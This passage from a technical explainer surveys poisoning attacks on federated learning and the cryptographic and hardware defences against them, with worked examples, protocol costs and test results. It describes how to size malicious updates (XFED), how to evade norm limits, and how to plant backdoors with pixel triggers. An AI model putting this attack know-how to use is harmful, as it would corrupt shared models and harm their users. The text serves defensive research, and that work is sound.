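Each fake client is cheap, but an attacker would need a great many of them. In a federation with a billion real phones, the attacker would have to add 250 million fake ones to make up 20% of the total, about 10 million to make up 1%, and about 100,000 to make up 0.01%.

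Whether this is feasible depends on how well the server checks that a client is a genuine device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems have adequate protection. They say a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before deploying federated learning. They also cite a news report that Facebook removed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which suggests that such numbers are plausible for ordinary accounts. A fake phone is harder to create if the server requires proof from the device's hardware or operating system, and Mouri and colleagues agree that such checks could make these attacks impractical.

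### Attackers who never communicate

Mouri and colleagues propose a different way to reduce the cost. Most attacks assume that malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. Coordinating 200,000 phones would require a control server, which is expensive to run and could give the attack away. In their attack, XFED, each infected phone works alone, without knowing the aggregation rule or seeing other phones' updates.

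The malware first trains honestly to get a result $\phi$, then moves it in the opposite direction:

$$\phi_{\text{mal}} = \phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert} .$$

The attacker must choose $\mu$, the size of the move, without seeing how much honest clients differ. XFED estimates this difference from how far the global model has moved between rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times the median deviation from it. $\mu$ is the length (norm) of the vector of these values. If there were one parameter and its last five changes were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, the median would be 1.0 and the median deviation 0.1, so $\mu$ would be 1.4.

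The largest test divided the Purchase data among simulated clients and made 20% of them malicious. In the MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks, the 20% are fake clients. The text gives the total as 50,000 clients, with the server selecting 500 per round, but the results table lists 10,000. The next table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, from a starting accuracy between 72% and 75%.

| Server's method | XFED | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
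|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Trimmed mean | 61 | 59 | 62 |
| Median | 45 | 23 | 43 |
| MultiKrum | 40 | 45 | 41 |
| FLAME | 71 | 4 | 4 |
| FLTrust | 3 | 5 | 4 |

XFED did about as well as the fake-client attacks against most of the aggregation rules and far better against FLAME, so an attack can do damage without coordination. Only FLTrust, which needs trusted data on the server, stopped all three attacks. In separate tests, FLTrust's accuracy on Purchase fell from 74% to 62% when the classes in that data became less balanced.

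Mouri and colleagues disagree with the 2022 conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Their main experiments do not test that conclusion, because the 20% share they use is 2,000 times the proposed limit for poisoned updates. They also tried smaller shares on MNIST, down to 1%, and report that 5% was enough to defeat five defences, including FLAME. None of their experiments used norm bounding on its own, which is the defence Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

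Removing coordination also eliminates only part of the attacker's work. The attacker still has to infect the phones, gain control of their operating systems and keep the malware compatible with the app. Malware that spreads by itself or through a popular app could reduce the work per phone, but the paper does not estimate how many phones it would reach.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of attackers in each test. The next table shows how many malicious updates the server would receive on average over the whole of training.

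| Test | Malicious share of updates | Total updates | Malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST, poisoned updates | 0.01% | 25,000 | 2.5 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST, poisoned data | 0.1% | 25,000 | 25 |
| *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 20,000 | 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, fewest attackers | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Khan and colleagues, Stack Overflow, lower threshold | 2% | 75,000 | 1,500 |
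| Mouri and colleagues, Purchase, 500 clients per round | 20% | 250,000 | 50,000 |

None of the replies tests an attack at 0.01%, so the finding that norm bounding stops untargeted attacks at that level still stands if the 0.01% estimate is right. No experiment has yet settled whether norm bounding also stops backdoors on rare inputs at that level.

### Defences and incidents in deployed systems

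Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. Eleven list no protection against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform offers the defence Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic project Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. The survey does not show which defences deployed services use, because several of the platforms are research simulators and companies may add their own defences to the others.

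It may also understate the protection available. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which in federated learning often involves shortening each client's update before adding noise. This shortening is norm bounding, even when it is done for privacy. Papers also disagree about current practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that applications use only plain averaging, while *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* describes norm bounding as widely adopted in industry.

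None of these studies names a deployed federated system that someone has poisoned. Mouri and colleagues describe how malware could attack Gboard, but call the scenario hypothetical. They cite real malware, namely Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems. These cases show that attackers can take over devices quietly, but the paper does not report that any of this malware interfered with federated training.

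The lack of a known case of poisoning is weak evidence of safety, because a provider could easily miss a small loss of accuracy or a backdoor on a rare phrase.

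## Secure aggregation: checking updates the server cannot see

A server normally has to inspect each client's update to look for poisoning, but an update can reveal the data it was computed from. Secure aggregation, which half of the 14 platforms surveyed by Chen and colleagues offer, protects clients by showing the server only the sum of the updates. This also hides attackers' updates, so the server cannot run Krum, FLAME or FLDetector, or measure an individual update's length to apply norm bounding.

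Several protocols try to resolve this conflict by making each client prove something about its hidden update. Another approach is to inspect the updates inside hardware that the server's operator cannot look into.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 3. They add masks of 3, −5 and 2, so the server receives 5, 0 and 5. Because the masks sum to zero, the masked updates have the same total as the originals, 10. The server learns this total without learning any client's update.

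Each mask combines numbers that pairs of clients share. Here the first and second clients share 1, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share −4. In each pair, the earlier client adds the shared number and the later one subtracts it:

| Client | Update | Mask | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 5 |

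The clients can agree on these numbers without communicating directly. Each has a private key and a public key, and any two clients get the same secret seed when each combines its own private key with the other's public key. The server passes on the public keys but cannot calculate the seed. Both clients then expand the seed into one random-looking number per parameter. The arithmetic wraps round at a large fixed number, like hours on a clock, so the size of a masked value reveals nothing. With 1,000 clients there would be 499,500 pairs, so in the version that *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) builds on, each client shares seeds with only a small set of neighbours.

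Suppose the third client loses its connection before sending anything. The server receives 5 and 0, which sum to 5, but the other two clients' updates sum to 7. The totals differ because nothing cancels 2 and −4, the numbers those clients shared with the third.

Clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares and giving these to their neighbours. In Shamir's method, a secret of 8 could be the value of the line $8 + 3x$ at $x = 0$, and three neighbours would receive the values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 11, 14 and 17. Any two of them can recover the line, and with it the secret, but one alone learns nothing about the secret. Once enough neighbours send their shares, the server can work out 2 and −4 and remove them, which gives 5 − 2 + 4 = 7.

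But if the third client was only slow and its 5 arrives later, the server could remove the masks and read the 3. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own. If a client drops out, its neighbours reveal shares of its pairwise secrets, and if it finishes, they reveal shares of its second mask. They must never reveal both for the same client, so they first have to agree on who dropped out.

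### Proving that an update is short

If the third client sends −27 instead of 3, the total becomes −20, and the server cannot tell who caused it. A malicious client can also spoil the total by using a mask that does not match its partners' masks. The server therefore needs evidence that each update is acceptable and that the masks cancel.

*RoFL*, by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, provides both with cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server cannot read the number inside, and the client cannot change it later. For a parameter $w$ and a mask $r$, the commitment is

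$$C = g^{w}h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the server can combine the envelopes without opening them. The client also sends $g^r$, which allows the server to check that the masks add up correctly. Finally, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the hidden numbers are within a limit.

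The limit can apply to each parameter or to the Euclidean norm of the whole update. Checking the norm alone can fail because the arithmetic wraps round. If it wrapped at 101, the squares of the update (10, 1) would sum to 101, which counts as 0, so the update would appear to have zero length. Clients must therefore also prove that every parameter is small.

For a model with 262,000 parameters, the norm proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. Each client's upload grew from about 1 MB to 75 MB, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

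When the limit applies to each parameter, the server can save time by checking only a random sample of parameters, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. This cut the client's work from 154 seconds to 9. If a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters, as *RoFL* assumes, checking about 3,700 of the 262,000 parameters misses it only once in 100 million times. But an attacker who knows about the sampling could break the limit in a single parameter, which the sample would include only 1.4% of the time. *RoFL* argues that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues, discussing another protocol that checks a sample, object that a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model.

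### Clients that check one another

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a much wider range of checks. The server can use any pass-or-fail test that depends on one client's update and public numbers, as long as the test can be written as a series of additions and multiplications.

Each client splits its update and a proof that the update passes the check into shares for all the other clients. Those clients each carry out part of the check on their shares and publish a short result. The server combines these results to learn whether the update passes. The clients then add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total.

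Some of the clients doing the checking may lie. Suppose four clients hold the shares 11, 14, 17 and 20 from the line above, and the second reports 15 instead of 14. The other three points still lie on one line, so the server can identify 15 as false. This error correction works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The server can then drop an invalid update and finish the round. In RoFL, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out, one invalid update can force the server to abandon the round, so a single attacker could repeatedly stop training.

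EIFFeL protects clients' privacy even if the server breaks the rules, but it relies on the server to reject bad updates, assuming the server's operator wants a good model. If the server wrongly rejects an honest client, that client can prove it from the public record, and everyone stops the protocol.

The work rises with the square of the number of clients, because each client checks every other client. With 100 clients and 1,000 parameters, a round took 2.4 seconds and each client transferred 13.3 MB. With 10,000 parameters, these rose to about 20 seconds and 132 MB. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had to compress larger models, and compressing a CIFAR-10 model from 273,000 parameters to 10,000 lowered its accuracy by about 7%.

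They tested four checks: a limit on the update's norm, a limit on its distance from an update the server computes on public data, and two tests of its direction. The seven attacks were reversed signs, boosted updates, random noise, Min-Max, Min-Sum and two backdoors, with 5% or 10% of clients malicious. Apart from the loss on CIFAR-10, the checks worked about as well on hidden updates as on visible ones. This is good evidence that the cryptography preserves the defence, but the attacks were standard and none was tailored to the check it faced.

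### Reducing the bandwidth

RoFL's uploads are large because the client sends a commitment for every parameter. In ACORN, one 256-bit commitment covers the entire update. The client can prove that each parameter or the norm is within a limit, or that its input contains only zeros and a set number of ones, which is useful for counting.

For an image model with 273,000 parameters, adding the norm proof raised a client's time per round from 21 to 100 seconds on a laptop but increased the data the client sent by less than 1%. The cryptographic steps took about three times as long on a Pixel 6 Pro phone.

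ACORN has two versions. ACORN-detect stops the round if any client cheats. ACORN-robust identifies the cheating clients and continues without them, but it requires more exchanges of messages and a server that follows the protocol. The table compares the protocols, using Bell and colleagues' estimates of the data each client sends in a round with 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters. Ordinary secure aggregation, with no checks, needs about 1 MB.

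| Protocol | What the server can check | If one client cheats | Data per client | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size of parameters, norm | Round stops | Over 51 MB | Three adaptive backdoor attacks |
| EIFFeL | Any test of a single update | Server removes the update | 240 GB | Seven standard attacks |
| ACORN-detect | Size of parameters, norm, number of ones | Round stops | 1.0 MB | None |
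| ACORN-robust | Same as ACORN-detect | Server removes the update | 1.4 MB | None |

The EIFFeL figure is extrapolated from a much smaller test. Bell and colleagues measured the running time of ACORN-detect only, and relied on earlier studies for evidence that norm limits stop poisoning.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three exchanges, whereas ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. However, each client in Armadillo does about 1.6 times as much computation. Armadillo also removes invalid updates, and its parameters assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious.

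The earlier protocols RoFL and ACORN-detect both promise privacy even if the server breaks the rules. Ma and colleagues say nobody has proved that this promise still holds once clients add proofs about their updates. Bell and colleagues say the full version of their paper contains a proof that it does for ACORN-detect. Ma and colleagues' own protocol, Armadillo, assumes a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can.

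### A valid proof for a harmful update

None of these proofs shows that an update came from honest training. If the limit in the three-client example is 6, the third client can send −6 with a valid proof, and the total falls from 10 to 1. Under Armadillo's formal guarantee, malicious clients can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range, but they cannot affect the result in any other way.

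The attacker will also know the check, because honest clients need to know the limit to stay within it. In EIFFeL, the server posts its test on a public board. The masks hide honest clients' updates from other clients, which makes an attacker with full information less realistic. But this makes little difference to norm bounding, because the attack by Fenaux and colleagues only has to scale a malicious update to the known limit.

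*RoFL* includes the most informative tests, because all three attacks adapt to the norm limit. One keeps the update within the limit throughout training, and the others are Neurotoxin and the attack from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*. A single boosted update failed under the limit. When one malicious client took part in every round, the result depended on the target:

- **Common inputs.** The attacker wanted the model to read ordinary 7s as 1s, or to label green cars as birds. With a suitable limit, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time.
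- **Rare inputs.** The targets were European-style 7s and aeroplanes of one particular airline. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

The attacker can also make a common input rare. Adding a small pattern of pixels to the common images raised the backdoor's accuracy by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. Training on mislabelled examples was also an effective attack on rare inputs.

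*RoFL* still recommends norm limits because they stop the easiest attack, in which one client replaces the model in a single round. A slow attack requires the server to select the attacker repeatedly, which is unlikely among hundreds of thousands of phones but normal among ten hospitals.

### Which defences work on hidden updates

The easiest checks to enforce need only one client's update and some public numbers. Examples include limits on the update's length and comparisons with the previous global update or with an update the server computes itself. FLTrust's comparison could therefore become a pass-or-fail check, though FLTrust also weights each update differently, and these protocols do not.

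Defences that act on the total or the finished model need no proof. The server can still add CRFL's noise or fine-tune the model on clean data. It can also train FLCert's groups separately and use secure aggregation within each one, but small groups provide little privacy. In a group of two, each client can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's.

Krum, MultiKrum and FLAME are harder to run on hidden updates because they compare clients with one another. Trimmed mean and the median are also harder because they sort every client's value for each parameter. An earlier protocol, BREA, does run MultiKrum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates and requires every client to help calculate all of those distances. With 250 clients and 1,000 parameters, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that BREA was 18.5 times slower than EIFFeL, which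 puts a BREA round at more than three minutes.

It may be easier to change the defence than to extend the cryptography. *OPA* (2024) combines secure aggregation with a robust rule in which each client sends only zeros and ones. The client then has to prove only that its input consists of zeros and ones, which limits it to one vote on each entry. Attackers can still vote the wrong way on every entry, but they cannot give their votes more weight than other clients' votes.

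### Inspecting updates inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by a digital fingerprint. A client can check this statement and then encrypt its update so that only that program can read it. The program can read every update, so it can run Krum or any other rule without special proofs. Of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey, only Huawei's lists this kind of hardware.

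Google described a system of this type, confidential federated computations, in 2024. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the source code and records the permitted programs in a public log. Outsiders can verify what the server is able to do with the data by rebuilding a program from its source and comparing its fingerprint with the log.

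In 2025 Google reported using the system to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary, and later to study how people use AI features. Both uses produce statistics rather than train a shared model, so they do not show how well the system would handle poisoned updates. Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the clients sent honest updates. Publishing the code also lets attackers see exactly which rule they face, so the rule has to withstand adaptive attacks.

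The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025 one group of researchers built Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory and defeats protections from both Intel and AMD. Another group's attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from newer machines, including keys that let the researchers forge Intel attestations. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not design their protections to withstand such attacks. In federated learning, however, the people with physical access may work for the server's operator, from whom the clients are trying to hide their updates. Clients could add masks as a second layer of protection, but the program inside the hardware would then see only the sum of the updates and could no longer inspect them individually.
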